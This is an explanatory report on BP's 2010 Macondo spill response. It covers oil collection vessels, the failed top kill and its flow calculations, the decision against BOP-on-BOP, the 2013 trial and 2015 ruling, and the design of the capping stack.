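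The tube collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days, an average of around 2,400 a day, or 4 percent of what was leaking. BP executives remembered peak rates of between 8,000 and 12,000 barrels a day. Even at those rates, video showed oil escaping around the tube, and the kink was still leaking.

BP had two more tubes, which Lynch said were wider and could have collected more. It had placed additional tubes on the sea floor by 23 May but never used them, because it removed the first one on 25 May to prepare for the top kill. Collecting more from the riser would have meant postponing the top kill, which BP hoped would stop the flow altogether.

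### The top hat

When the top kill failed, BP was ready to cut off the riser and put a top hat over the stub. A diamond saw meant to make a clean cut got stuck in the riser, so on 3 June BP used large hydraulic shears, which left a jagged edge. Because BP had built spare versions of the top hat, the crew could switch from the planned number 5 to number 4, which suited the rougher cut. The top hat was sending oil to the Discoverer Enterprise that night.

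BP took several steps to prevent hydrates. The crew pumped methanol into the top hat continuously while moving it into position. They filled the pipe leading up to the ship with nitrogen to keep seawater out, then pumped hot seawater down around it to keep the rising oil and gas warm. Open vents let out the oil that the ship could not take.

By 8 June the top hat was collecting nearly 15,000 barrels a day, about six times the tube's average. The Discoverer Enterprise had to stay within five feet of its position, even while pumping its oil into another vessel. It could store just over 100,000 barrels, about a week's collection.

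Tyagi and colleagues thought BP should have considered removing the riser much earlier. The teams' guiding principle was "don't make it worse", and cutting off the kinked riser would let oil escape faster at first. But the flow was wearing the kink away, so the restriction would not last.

Their comparison assumes that the leak grows steadily from a minimum rate, Q<sub>min</sub>, to a maximum rate, Q<sub>max</sub>, as the kink erodes over *n* days. The total released would be:

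*n* × (Q<sub>min</sub> + Q<sub>max</sub>) / 2

If BP instead cut the riser at once and took *m* days to fit a sealed device that restricted the flow as much as the original kink, the total over the same period would be:

*m* × Q<sub>max</sub> + (*n* − *m*) × Q<sub>min</sub>

The second total is smaller whenever *m* is less than half of *n*. For example, if the kink would take two weeks to erode, cutting the riser would give the smaller total as long as BP could fit the new device in under a week.

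This is a good argument against ruling out every repair that makes the leak worse for a few days. It is weaker as a criticism of BP's timing, because it assumes that a sealed device is ready to install. The top hat fitted loosely and could not hold the oil back. Using it earlier might have caught more oil, but it would not have restricted the flow as the kink had.

### The Q4000 and the Helix Producer

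The Q4000 had pumped mud into the well during the top kill. BP then reversed the flow, as Richard Garwin had suggested in May, so that oil came up through the choke line to the ship. The ship had no room to store the oil, so BP had to burn it. BP found a suitable burner in France on 30 May, had it in Louisiana by 2 June and started burning oil on 16 June. Fireboats sprayed water to protect nearby vessels from the heat.

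Commission staff put the Q4000's maximum at 10,000 barrels a day, while BP put it at 8,000. BP's total of 200,000 barrels for the ship averages about 7,000 a day.

The Helix Producer, a production ship, was part of the long-term system. It was connected to the kill line through a freestanding riser, a pipe about 4,000 feet long that was anchored to the sea floor and held upright by a float below the surface. A flexible hose ran from the top of the pipe to the ship. This arrangement let the ship leave and return more quickly in a storm. The Department of Energy estimated that a hurricane would interrupt collection for four days instead of ten.

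The Helix Producer started collecting oil on 12 July and was taking more than 20,000 barrels a day by 13 July. BP's total was still only about 28,000 barrels a day, because it had removed the top hat to make room for the capping stack. The ship stopped collecting on 14 July, when BP began closing the stack.

### Less than half the flow

The table compares BP's collection capacity with the well's flow. The government's final estimates put the flow at 62,200 barrels a day when the spill began on 20 April and 52,700 when it ended on 15 July, and the table assumes a steady decline between the two. The planned figures come from the Department of the Interior's *The Ongoing Administration-Wide Response to the Deepwater BP Oil Spill*.

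| Date in 2010 | Equipment | Capacity, barrels a day | Flow, barrels a day | Share of flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Top hat | 15,000 | 57,000 | 26% |
| 17 June | Top hat and Q4000 | 25,000 | 56,000 | 45% |
| End of June, planned | Top hat, Q4000 and Helix Producer | 40,000–53,000 | 54,000 | 74–98% |
| Mid-July, planned | Sealed cap with freestanding risers | 60,000–80,000 | 53,000 | All |

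With both ships running in mid-June, about 31,000 barrels a day still went into the sea. At his 18 June briefing, Allen reported that BP had recovered 25,000 barrels in 24 hours. He gave 35,000 barrels a day as the most probable flow, which implied that BP was catching about 70 percent of the oil, when the true share was 45 percent.

Department of Energy figures show that daily collection fell to 10,000 barrels on 15 June, when lightning stopped the Discoverer Enterprise, and peaked at 27,000 on 22 June. From 4 to 28 June, BP recovered 462,000 barrels, about a third of what left the well in that time.

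Suttles told commission staff he was surprised that a capacity of 25,000 barrels a day was not enough. BP's low expectations matter when judging whether it could have collected more oil, because it had little reason to look for more ships if it thought it had enough.

### Whether BP could have found more ships

Lynch told commission staff that only the supply of suitable ships had limited how fast BP could add capacity. Each ship needed equipment to process oil and gas, and thrusters to hold position without anchors. A senior Coast Guard official disagreed, saying BP had not considered options such as ships on charter to other companies until the government pushed it.

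BP's claim is most convincing for early May. The company said the Discoverer Enterprise was the only drill ship of its kind in the world with permanent oil-processing equipment. Several BP executives said it was the only collection ship available when they lowered the cofferdam.

The Coast Guard official's account fits better with what happened in June. In a letter of 8 June, Rear Admiral Watson asked for "parallel, continuous and contingency collection processes" (Fountain and Krauss, 2010, *Coast Guard Toughens Oversight of BP's Effort*). BP offered a system that would be complete by mid-July. On 11 June Watson replied that the plans did not "go far enough to mobilize redundant resources" and gave the company 48 hours to find more capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010). BP then outlined a way to collect more than 50,000 barrels a day by the end of June. In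 a statement reposted by eNews Park Forest, Watson said this was two weeks earlier than BP had first proposed.

This suggests that BP had not been moving as fast as it could, but the letters were only part of the reason for the new plan. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo production plan* (2010) noted that BP had already identified most elements of it. The shuttle tanker Loch Rannoch was also coming from the North Sea and due between 12 and 15 June, according to another Allen briefing published by the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council. It must have set out before Watson's second letter.

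BP also missed the earlier deadline of the end of June. The Helix Producer, which the plan needed to reach 50,000 barrels a day, did not start until July 12. The government's pressure therefore moved up the planned date more than it sped up collection.

The best evidence against BP's claim is its handling of another drill ship, the Discoverer Clear Leader. In a letter to Watson on 9 June, BP suggested this ship could collect 5,000 to 10,000 barrels a day through the kill line. BP later reported that the ship had been fully modified, but BP never used it to collect oil. If the Clear Leader had started on the same day as the Q4000 and worked until the Helix Producer took over, it could have kept 130,000 to 260,000 barrels out of the Gulf, about 3 to 5 percent of the spill.

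## The top kill and the decision not to cap the well in May

From 26 to 28 May, BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy drilling mud into the flowing well, an operation called the top kill, but it failed. On 29 May, BP and the government dropped a plan to cap the well because they feared it was damaged below the sea floor and would leak there if they closed it. Oil ran into the Gulf for another 47 days before BP closed the well with a different device, and it did not leak as they had feared.

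### How a top kill works

Ships pump mud down to the sea floor and into the blowout preventer through its choke and kill lines. At first nearly all of the mud flows up and escapes through the leaks with the oil. But the mud and oil have to share the same gaps, and pushing more fluid through a gap takes more pressure. If the crew pumps fast enough, the pressure in the blowout preventer rises above that of the oil coming from below. The oil stops, the mud moves down the well, and its weight begins to hold back the reservoir. The crew can then slow the pumps and send cement after the mud.

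The pressure needed to push fluid through a gap rises with the square of the flow, so doubling the flow takes four times the pressure. If the gap is wide, the crew has to pump very fast to build up enough pressure.

A well-control contractor who worked on the top kill told staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the flow rate did not affect the operation's chance of success. He said success depended on the size of the opening and would have been just as likely if the well had been leaking 10 barrels a day. The staff spoke to nobody else who agreed. The size of the opening does determine how fast the crew must pump, but nobody could see the opening, and the flow rate was the best evidence of its size.

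The flow also matters because the mud has to sink through rising oil. *Viscoelastic Suppression of Gravity-Driven Counterflow Instability* (2010), a physics paper, suggests that turbulence between the two streams may have broken the mud into droplets, which would not have built up into a heavy column. In the paper's experiments, a substitute mud that thickened when stirred stayed together at flow speeds approaching those at Macondo.

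In a junk shot, the crew pumps in debris, such as golf balls and pieces of tire rubber, which ideally catches on the drill pipe and the partly closed rams. If enough of it sticks, the mud has a smaller gap to fill.

### Why 80 barrels a minute was not enough

BP hired a Norwegian company to model the top kill at different flow rates. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that the top kill was unlikely to work if the well was leaking more than 15,000 barrels a day. That limit was apparently based on BP pumping 40 to 45 barrels of mud a minute, without junk. Engineers from the national laboratories ran their own model using the official flow estimate of 5,000 barrels a day.

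| Quantity | Barrels a minute | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Oil flow in the laboratories' model | 3.5 | 5,000 |
| BP's limit on the oil flow | 10 | 15,000 |
| Oil flow in late May, by the government's later estimate | 42 | 60,000 |
| Mud rate needed, by the laboratories' model | More than 20 | More than 29,000 |
| Mud rate assumed in BP's limit | 40–45 | 58,000–65,000 |
| Highest mud rate BP reached | 80 | 115,000 |
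| Mud rate needed, by Tyagi and colleagues' estimate | 109 | 157,000 |

Tyagi and colleagues, petroleum engineers at Louisiana State University, worked out their estimate from pressures recorded during the operation. They treated all the leaks as a single opening of fixed size. Before BP started pumping, the pressure was about 3,400 psi below the opening and 2,600 psi above it. With mud going in at 80 barrels a minute, the pressure below averaged about 6,000 psi. If only mud was passing through the opening at that point, the earlier flow of oil must have been:

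80 × √((3,400 − 2,600) / (6,000 − 2,600)) ≈ 39 barrels a minute

That is about 56,000 barrels a day, close to the government's later figure. BP had these readings by 28 May, so engineers could have made the same rough calculation that night.

BP's documents indicated that a pressure of 8,900 psi would stop the flow. The same method gives the pumping rate required to reach it:

80 × √((8,900 − 2,600) / (6,000 − 2,600)) ≈ 109 barrels a minute

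Tyagi and colleagues ignored mixing, erosion, and the different densities of mud and oil. Their calculation also assumes that the oil had stopped flowing at 6,000 psi, although they say stopping it would take 8,900 psi. If oil was still escaping alongside the mud, the opening was wider than they assumed, and BP would have needed to pump faster than 109 barrels a minute.

BP's ships could not have done this, because their pumps could deliver at most 80 barrels a minute. Tyagi and colleagues suggested adding pumps and using wider pipe to carry the mud down to the sea floor. By their formula, friction in the pipe rises with the pumping rate to the power of 1.75 and falls with the pipe's diameter to the power of 4.75. Going from 80 to 109 barrels a minute would increase the friction by about 70 percent, but a pipe only 12 percent wider would cancel the increase. The narrow connections at the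 blowout preventer would still have restricted the flow.

Pumping faster would also have put more stress on the blowout preventer and the casings. A BP chart shows a pressure limit of 8,000 psi during the top kill, which by the engineers' formula corresponds to pumping about 101 barrels a minute. That might have been just enough to stop the oil. The reservoir lost pressure as it emptied, and Tyagi and colleagues estimate that the pressure at the top of the closed well was 7,100 psi in July, down from a calculated 8,690 before the spill. If the pressure fell steadily, stopping the oil on 28 May would have taken about 8,000 psi. Nobody knew this in May, and mud pumped that fast might have worn the opening wider.

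### What people expected

BP's top-kill team started planning on 25 April. Remotely operated vehicles detached one of the blowout preventer's control pods on 5 May so that engineers could modify it at the surface, and refitted it on 18 May. On 25 May officials approved separate procedures for pumping the mud, the junk and the cement that would follow if the mud worked.

Estimates of the chance of success varied widely:

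- Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, publicly put it at 60 to 70 percent.
- Most of the people working on the top kill told Interior Secretary Salazar 70 percent, as Tooms remembered it.
- An MMS employee involved in the operation thought it was below 50 percent.
- A BP contractor who took part gave it a "tiny" chance.
- Doug Suttles of BP said he had avoided giving a figure and did not know why Hayward had.

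The MMS employee and the contractor gave their estimates to commission staff after the top kill had failed, so hindsight may have lowered them.

On the day the top kill began, a BP engineer told a senior administration official that it would not work if the flow was above 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that a government team was about to publish a minimum estimate of 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer then said there might be some margin above 13,000, and the operation went ahead. The official later told commission staff that if BP had spent a fraction of the top kill's resources on measuring the flow, it might have chosen methods more likely to work.

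Richard Vargo, a Halliburton manager who helped with the top kill, testified that he learned only later that BP had not expected it to work at such high flow rates. "I'm pretty angry," he said (Kunzelman, 2013, *Employee puzzled that BP didn't use design to cap spill*).

Chu's science advisors worried that debris from the junk shot could get stuck and keep mud from going down the well, or raise the pressure on the casings and the blowout preventer. Suttles saw a risk that the debris would clog the choke and kill lines, which BP might need later. Early on 25 May, Tom Knox of BP assured Chu and the advisors that the junk shot was "not an option under consideration", but officials approved the procedure for it the same day.

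### Three days of pumping

BP started pumping on the afternoon of 26 May, with Chu and some of his advisors in the Houston command center. The commission's staff counted one attempt a day, while the timeline agreed for trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana lists six in all.

| Date | Commission staff | Trial timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Mud only, at up to 53 barrels a minute | Two attempts with mud, then one with mud and junk |
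| 27 May | Mud at 25 barrels a minute and 15 junk shots | Two attempts with mud and junk |
| 28 May | Mud at up to 80 barrels a minute and two junk shots | One attempt with mud and junk |

The two accounts probably differ mostly because they divide the attempts differently, but they also disagree about whether BP used junk on the first day. Tooms said BP brought back the junk shot after mud alone had failed, which fits both accounts.

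On the first attempt, the pressure in the well began to fall, as it would if mud were pushing the oil back, but then it leveled off. By the last attempt, pumping at the maximum rate made no further progress, and BP and the government agreed to stop.

For much of 27 May, BP and the government gave the public the impression that the top kill was working. That morning, Admiral Allen said BP had temporarily stopped the flow, but Suttles later said oil was still coming out (Los Angeles Times, *Obama defends handling of gulf oil spill*, 2010). BP then disclosed that it had stopped pumping the night before because engineers saw too much mud escaping with the oil (Krauss and Broder, 2010).

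After announcing that the top kill had failed, Suttles declined to give odds that the top hat would work. "I'm not going to quote a number," he said in Scientific American's *"Top kill" fails to stop flow of oil in Gulf of Mexico*.

### The rupture disks

BP's engineers met through the night of 28 May to work out what had gone wrong with the top kill. This was one of the meetings that government officials insisted on joining. The engineers' explanation centered on a steel tube, 16 inches across, that surrounded the production casing. For more than 1,000 feet, at about 10,000 feet below sea level, this tube was the outermost barrier between the well and the rock.

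The casing had three sets of rupture disks, weak points that were meant to fail before the steel around them did. When a well is producing, hot oil warms the fluid trapped between the casings. The fluid expands, and without an outlet it could crush the production casing. The disks had two pressure limits:

- They would burst outward if the pressure between the two casings reached 7,500 psi, well before the production casing would collapse at 11,140 psi.
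- They would collapse inward if the pressure outside the 16-inch casing reached 1,600 psi, before the casing itself would collapse at 2,340 psi.

Once a disk failed in either direction, it left a small hole into the rock.

BP thought the disks might have collapsed inward on 20 April. Heavy mud left over from drilling surrounded the 16-inch casing. If light oil and gas had replaced the mud inside it, the pressure outside could have exceeded the pressure inside by more than 1,600 psi. Mud pumped in during the top kill would then have leaked out through the holes instead of building up in the well, which would explain why the pressure leveled off.

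BP also believed it had pumped in more mud than had come back out. The missing mud must have gone into the rock, either through the disks or at the bottom of the well. The government's scientists accepted BP's figures for the missing mud but doubted BP's account of where it had gone.

| Explanation | Where the mud went | Who favored it | Implication for capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed disks | Sideways into the rock | BP in May | Oil could escape through the same holes if BP closed the well |
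| Oil flowing outside the production casing | Down the production casing and into the rock at the bottom | National laboratories team in May | Oil would press on the disks from inside if BP closed the well |
| Too much flow | Back up and out of the riser | Several government scientists in retrospect; Tyagi and colleagues | No sign of damage below the sea floor |

The laboratories team calculated that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped through the disks. They thought it more likely that mud had gone down the production casing while oil kept rising through the annulus around it. This explanation was only slightly more reassuring than BP's theory, because oil would still be next to the disks.

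The best explanation for the top kill's failure is that the flow was too strong. This fits the later measurements of the leak and the mud that engineers saw escaping on the first night. The well also held pressure in July, which would have been unlikely if the 16-inch casing had open holes.

Tyagi and colleagues showed that the pressure could have leveled off in an undamaged well. Some of the mud may have sunk a short way and then stayed suspended in the rising oil, forming a column that stopped growing. During pumping at 80 barrels a minute, the pressure fell by 700 psi, equal to the pressure of only 821 feet of pure mud. Alternatively, the mud and oil may have widened the leaks, so that the same pumping rate produced less pressure.

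### Dropping the second blowout preventer

Before the top kill, BP had told Chu and Salazar that if the operation failed, the next step might be BOP-on-BOP. BP would cut the riser, remove the upper part of the failed blowout preventer (BOP) and lower a second one onto what was left. The new BOP could then shut the well.

BP and the government dropped the BOP-on-BOP plan on 29 May, the day after the last top kill attempt, because of the collapsed-disk theory. If oil was in the annulus and the disks had failed, closing the top of the well would cause an underground blowout. They turned to collecting the oil until a relief well was ready. Officials warned that oil might keep flowing until August, and that cutting the riser for the top hat could temporarily increase the flow by as much as 20 percent (Broder and Calmes, 2010).

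The theory behind this large change of plan was unproven. According to the court, BP gave the government three possible explanations for the failure, including one related to the flow. BP called the disk theory "plausible" and the other two "possible". Tooms later told commission staff that the disk theory was one of several plausible ones. On 31 May, two days after BOP-on-BOP was dropped, BP and the government's scientists agreed only that "one interpretation" of the data pointed to a problem with the well's integrity.

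Leaving the well uncapped could be justified even if the disks were probably intact, because an underground blowout could have been much worse than the existing leak. Assuming the flow declined steadily, about 2.1 million barrels left the well between 7 June and 15 July, so closing it on 7 June would have saved at most that much. Losing a fifth of the reservoir would have released 22 million barrels, so a one-in-ten chance of such a loss would have canceled out the benefit. A relief well might have cut an underground blowout short, but nobody expected one to reach the Macondo well before August.

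The decision's weakness was the lack of further testing. The pressure readings from the top kill suggested a flow of about 56,000 barrels a day, which would have explained why the top kill failed even if the well was undamaged. The government's scientists doubted BP's theory, but they didn't rule it out or challenge the claim about missing mud on which it was based.

### The case against BP

The trial on BP's response opened in New Orleans on 30 September 2013. BP's opponents, known as the Aligned Parties, were private plaintiffs, the states of Alabama and Louisiana, Transocean and Halliburton. According to Claims Journal, a finding that BP had prolonged the spill could have saved Transocean and Halliburton as much as 70 percent of any judgments against them.

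The most serious charge from Transocean and the other parties was that BP's low flow estimates had led to a series of bad decisions. They argued that the estimates misled officials into letting BP try a top kill that its own engineers did not expect to work above 15,000 barrels a day. When the top kill failed, BP blamed the disks instead of the flow, and the government gave up on BOP-on-BOP. Brad Brian, speaking for the parties, called BP's explanation "a false diagnosis", according to HuffPost's *BP's missteps delayed its 2010 spill response, trial witnesses say*.

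Robert Turlak, Transocean's manager of subsea engineering, had worked on the BOP-on-BOP plan and called it the "obvious solution". Kunzelman reported that the equipment was ready in early June. Turlak testified that "we were so close" and said nobody had ever told him why BP scrapped the plan.

The Aligned Parties also argued that BP should have had capping equipment before it drilled. Daily Kos (2013) published excerpts from the plaintiffs' brief after the trial. The plaintiffs wrote that BP had ranked a deepwater blowout as its greatest risk in the Gulf but had spent no time or money preparing to stop one at the source. They cited a 1991 industry study that described a very similar blowout, and a 2004 incident in the eastern Mediterranean in which responders put one blowout preventer on another. BP's January 2010 response guide listed capping stacks as a possible tool in deep water. The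 plaintiffs argued that BP could probably have closed the well within 24 days if a capping stack had been ready on 20 April.

Ed Ziegler, a drilling consultant who testified for the plaintiffs, thought a prepared company could have done it in seven. BP's lawyer attacked his credentials, noting that he also claimed expertise in circular saws and hospital safety.

BP's lawyer Mike Brock replied that it "defies comprehension" that the company would attempt a top kill it knew would fail, according to Courthouse News. Courthouse News also reported testimony from Iain Adams, an expert for BP, that a junk shot could have worked at any flow rate and that BOP-on-BOP could not have worked any earlier than the top kill. James Dupree, who had led BP's work to stop the well, said that BOP-on-BOP "was not ready". He had also worried about lowering several hundred tons of equipment onto a damaged blowout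 preventer, and about opening cracks to the sea floor.

Dupree and Turlak could both have been right, because equipment that was not ready on 26 May could have been ready in early June. BP therefore had a good reason to try the top kill first. The decision on 29 May to abandon BOP-on-BOP is harder to defend.

BP argued that its planning was as good as anyone else's. Robert Bea, an engineering professor who testified against BP, conceded that other oil companies had no capping stacks suitable for deep water either. He said their response plans looked as if one group had written them all "using cut-and-paste technology".

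### What the judge found in 2015

Judge Carl Barbier found on 15 January 2015 that the technology to build a capping stack had existed before the blowout, and that building one in advance, or at least planning one, would have saved time. But no regulation specifically required a company to have a capping stack, and oil companies did not normally keep one ready. BP's response plan complied with both the rules and industry practice.

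Barbier acknowledged that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, citing a 1932 ruling on tugboats without working radios. He wrote that the evidence could arguably support a finding of negligence in BP's planning, but he did not decide the point. The parties had asked him whether BP's conduct justified punitive damages or a larger share of the blame, and he ruled that it justified neither. BP's share of the fault for the disaster stayed at 67 percent, with 30 percent for Transocean and 3 percent for Halliburton.

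Barbier gave several reasons for finding no proof that BP's lies about the flow rate had delayed the capping of the well:

- **Government officials had not relied on BP's figure when they approved the top kill.** Marcia McNutt testified that nobody in the government had any confidence in it, and Tom Hunter, Chu's deputy for the response, said that "we didn't know what the flow was".
- **The top kill was less risky than BOP-on-BOP.** It posed less danger to the casings, and BP could still try BOP-on-BOP afterward. If BP had started with BOP-on-BOP and failed, a top kill might have been impossible.
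- **The limit of 15,000 barrels a day may have applied only to mud.** The junk shot gave the operation a chance at higher flows, and one attempt seemed to work for a moment.
- **The Aligned Parties had not proved that BP's disk theory was dishonest.** Government scientists had analyzed the data themselves, preferred other explanations and still could not rule it out.

He concluded that BP and the government had "genuine concerns" about BOP-on-BOP and had not acted unreasonably.

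His conclusion about the disk theory is convincing, because the government had its own scientists and data. His finding that officials had not relied on BP's figure of 5,000 barrels a day is weaker. The laboratories had used that figure in their model of the top kill, whatever their leaders thought of it. BP had also told Chu's advisors the day before the operation that it was not considering a junk shot, so the lower limit applied to the plan as they understood it.

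Barbier was also right that a failed top kill left room on the blowout preventer for BOP-on-BOP, but the failure led BP and the government to abandon that option within a day.

The Aligned Parties argued that honest flow figures would have led officials to choose a different method. The ruling does not consider whether such figures might instead have led BP to bring bigger pumps.

### Whether BP could have capped the well earlier

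The strongest argument for earlier capping depends on work that BP could have done before April 2010. If the plaintiffs' estimate of 24 days was right, a ready-made capping stack would have closed the well on 14 May. About 3.5 million barrels, 70 percent of the total, left the well after that date. Even if the estimate was several weeks too optimistic, the stack would have kept a very large amount of oil from escaping.

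Tyagi and colleagues concluded that BP could also have brought the well under control in the first weeks of June if it had replaced the failed blowout preventer immediately after the top kill. They saw advantages in either replacing the whole device or putting a new one on its lower part, as BOP-on-BOP would have done. The connections at those points could withstand higher pressure than the one BP eventually used, and crews could have lowered pipe through the new blowout preventer to inspect the well and pump mud in at the bottom.

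Their argument relies partly on later evidence. BP's crews detached the failed blowout preventer without trouble in September, after cement had sealed the well. In June they would have had to separate it, or its upper part, while oil rushed out. The well held pressure in July, but that does not prove it would have held in early June, when the reservoir had lost less pressure. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that 8,900 psi at the wellhead would put a load of 6,668 psi on the 16-inch casing, which was rated for 6,920 psi. But they thought months of fast flow had almost certainly weakened the well by July, so closing it earlier might have been safer in that respect.

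A stronger top kill might also have worked, but it would have needed new equipment. BP was already pumping as fast as it could, so Tyagi and colleagues' analysis does not support the claim by Bud's Offshore Energy that continuing the top kill on 28 May would probably have stopped the oil. But the analysis does make it reasonable to ask, as the blog does, why nobody tried again at a higher rate. BP could have looked for larger pumps in June while the top hat collected oil, although it would have had to keep the choke and kill lines free for mud.

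In hindsight, BP could probably have closed the well in June. But at the time, neither BP nor the government had a way to tell a sound well from a damaged one, or a plan for reopening the well quickly if it started to leak underground.

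## Designing, building and installing the capping stack

From 10 to 12 July, BP bolted a capping stack with three rams onto the failed blowout preventer. BP and the government had not yet decided to close the well. Oil could keep flowing through the open stack, so they could install it before determining whether the casings would hold.

### From an option to a three-ram stack

BP had a capping stack on its list of options by 23 April, the day after the rig sank, according to the timeline agreed for trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The capping team, led first by Harry Thierens and later by Richard Lynch, held its first formal meeting on 27 April. A peer assist on 11 May looked at the capping options and BOP-on-BOP, and another on 14 May covered BOP-on-BOP and a two-ram capping stack.

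After the top kill, BP and the government gave up on closing the well from the top because they feared it was damaged below the sea floor. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wrote that planning for the capping stack began in earnest in mid-June, with guidance from the national laboratories. BP, however, said it had designed, built and tested the stack alongside its quicker fixes, starting soon after the explosion (Schempf, 2010, *Officials dictate extreme caution in Macondo 'capping stack' test*).

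Both accounts can be right if BP kept working on the hardware while closing the well was ruled out. BP finished the stack by 30 June. The two weeks from mid-June would have been very little time to build one from nothing, even with the many off-the-shelf parts that Schempf mentions. But the trial timeline has no entry for the stack between the review of 14 May and its completion, so it is unclear how much BP had built by mid-June.

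By then the stack was also meant to collect oil. At a briefing published by the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, Admiral Allen described a bolted-on cap as a way to "recover all of the oil" through four lines to the surface, with a capacity of 80,000 barrels a day. As late as 9 July, BP planned to land the stack open and put a top hat on it to collect the oil, so the stack would be useful even if the well proved too weak to close.

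### How the stack worked

The top hat could not seal against the jagged stub of riser that BP's shears had left. Six bolts held the lower end of the stub to a flange, a flat steel ring made for joining pipes. The flange was on top of the flex joint, a coupling that had let the riser sway with the rig. If BP unbolted the stub, it would have a flat surface for attaching a new cap.

The new assembly had four main parts:

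- The transition spool, a short length of pipe, bolted to the flange. It had a connector on top for the stack to latch onto.
- Three rams could each close the bore. Tyagi and colleagues identified all three as blind shear rams. One was enough to block the flow, so the other two were backups.
- Choke and kill outlets on the sides gave the oil another way out when a ram was closed.
- Pressure sensors measured the pressure inside the stack.

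The side outlets let BP stop the flow gradually. It could close a ram, let the oil leave through the sides, and then restrict those outlets in stages. Engineers could watch the pressure rise and stop or reverse the process if the readings looked wrong.

The sealed joint also gave the stack uses that the top hat lacked. The top hat let surplus oil out through its vents and around its edge, so little pressure could build up inside it. With a tight seal, closing the stack's outlets would raise the pressure in the well. This could stop the flow and show whether the well was leaking underground, but it could also cause such a leak. If BP instead left the stack open and collected the oil, the seal would make it possible to capture the whole flow, given enough ships.

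The flange on the flex joint was an awkward place to attach the stack. BP had to make a pressure-tight joint there, which was time-consuming, as Tyagi and colleagues noted, and the flex joint would have to hold the well's pressure. But the crew did not have to remove the upper part of the blowout preventer while oil rushed out, as BOP-on-BOP would have required.

Tyagi and colleagues' main criticism was that BP could not lower tools or pipe into the well through the closed stack. On land and on platforms, crews can usually add an ordinary blowout preventer, including an annular preventer, on top of a capping stack. With that equipment, BP could have lowered instruments to find out which route the oil was taking, or filled the well with mud from the bottom if the casing was leaking. Tyagi and colleagues did not know why BP had left out this option. The omission mattered less because the well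 turned out to be sound, but nobody knew that when BP chose the design.

### Whether the old blowout preventer could carry the load

The blowout preventer leaned by two degrees, which put its top nearly two feet off center. Any weight added there would bend the structure as well as press down on it. The steel and connectors underneath had already been through an explosion and the loss of the rig. A government official told commission staff that weight had also been a concern with BOP-on-BOP.

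The capping stack was smaller than a full-sized blowout preventer, and BP concluded from its analysis, which the national laboratories supported, that the existing blowout preventer could bear it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Assessment of BP Response to RFI 3.2 Item 5* (2010), a set of slides dated 9 July, summarizes the laboratories' review. BP had calculated the stresses in the casing and the bending loads on the connectors, including cases in which the flex joint leaned further than it actually did. The results were within allowable limits for normal conditions. The reviewers also asked whether floats could take some of the weight. BP considered this but decided the floats would complicate the operation and the structure did not need them.

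The flex joint was a separate problem because it was made to bend. According to the trial timeline, it was leaning at 2.5 degrees, and the weight of the stack could have pushed it further over. From 2 to 4 July, the Discoverer Enterprise used a special tool to straighten it. By 9 July the flange leaned 2.4 degrees from vertical, only 0.4 degrees more than the blowout preventer. These figures are consistent if the original 2.5 degrees was measured relative to the blowout preventer, which would have put the flange at up to 4.5 degrees from vertical before the straightening.

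BP then wedged fourteen blocks into the flex joint so that it could not tilt again. The reviewers pointed out that the blocks would change how the load passed through the joint, and BP added this to its calculations.

The transition spool had the least strength to spare. The reviewers expected the load to bring it close to its yield point, where steel starts to deform permanently. BP could not produce the original quality certificates or a full history for the pipe used to make the spool, so it tested the pipe. Samples had the strength expected of that grade of steel, one section burst at 10,546 psi, and the finished spool held 7,500 psi.

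The highest wellhead pressure that BP and the government considered for a closed well was 8,900 psi. Seawater outside pressed back with roughly 2,200 psi, leaving a net outward pressure of about 6,700 psi on the spool. The 7,500 psi test exceeded this by about 12 percent, without accounting for the bending caused by the lean. The capping stack had a larger margin, having passed a test at 10,000 psi on 4 July.

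The laboratories' team had made fourteen recommendations and five findings, and BP needed the Energy Department's agreement on the findings. BP adopted five of the recommendations, planned to cover three more in its operating procedures, and adopted one in part. It did not adopt the other five. One of these concerned a valve on the mud boost line, a pipe entering the old equipment. Nobody could find a record of how tightly the valve's bolts had been fastened, and nobody could check them on the sea floor. The team suggested injecting a sealant. BP gave no information about injecting one and judged the possible leak paths to be small, but planned to watch the valve for leaks.

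One of the five findings was still open on 9 July. The reviewers wanted to approve the choice of a burst disk, a weak point that would release excess pressure before the assembly broke. This disk was separate from the rupture disks in the well's casing. BP had not yet sized or added one and said it would design suitable protection before closing the well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recorded plans to discuss pressure protection at a meeting on 15 July, the day BP closed the well.

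### Two accurate pressure sensors

The government also pressed BP to put two pressure sensors in the stack. They were accurate to within 2 psi, while the blowout preventer's only sensor was accurate to within 400 psi.

An error of 400 psi was too large, even in a well that could reach 8,900 psi, because the engineers needed to detect small changes. An underground leak could show up as pressure that rose too slowly or began to fall. In the first two weeks after the well was closed, the pressure rose by only about 300 psi, which the old sensor could have missed.

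Accurate readings also mattered for estimating the flow. Tyagi and colleagues' calculation from the top kill used a pressure difference of 800 psi across the leaks and gave a flow of about 56,000 barrels a day. If that difference were wrong by up to 400 psi in either direction, the flow could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 69,000 barrels a day. An error of 2 psi would change the estimate by only about 70 barrels a day.

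The calculation also requires the size of the opening. Nobody could measure the worn passages inside the blowout preventer, but BP had drawings of the capping stack. Ratzel, who helped lead the laboratories' team, said in his 2011 talk that analysts used several methods to calculate flow rates from the stack's pressure readings and got consistent results.

BP had not proved that the whole measuring system was as accurate as its sensors. The laboratories' reviewers asked for an analysis of its overall accuracy, but as of 9 July BP had given them no information on it. One pressure and temperature sensor had failed before the stack passed its integration test on 30 June. BP replaced it with a unit that held two pressure sensors and one temperature sensor and could withstand 15,000 psi. Engineers could compare the two pressure readings and notice if one went wrong.

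### Rehearsing each step

The integration test on 30 June checked that the stack and the spool worked together. BP moved them to Port Fourchon, Louisiana, and loaded them onto the drill ship Discoverer Inspiration on 3 July. BP separately tested a tool for splitting the old flange, in case the stub stuck after the bolts were removed.

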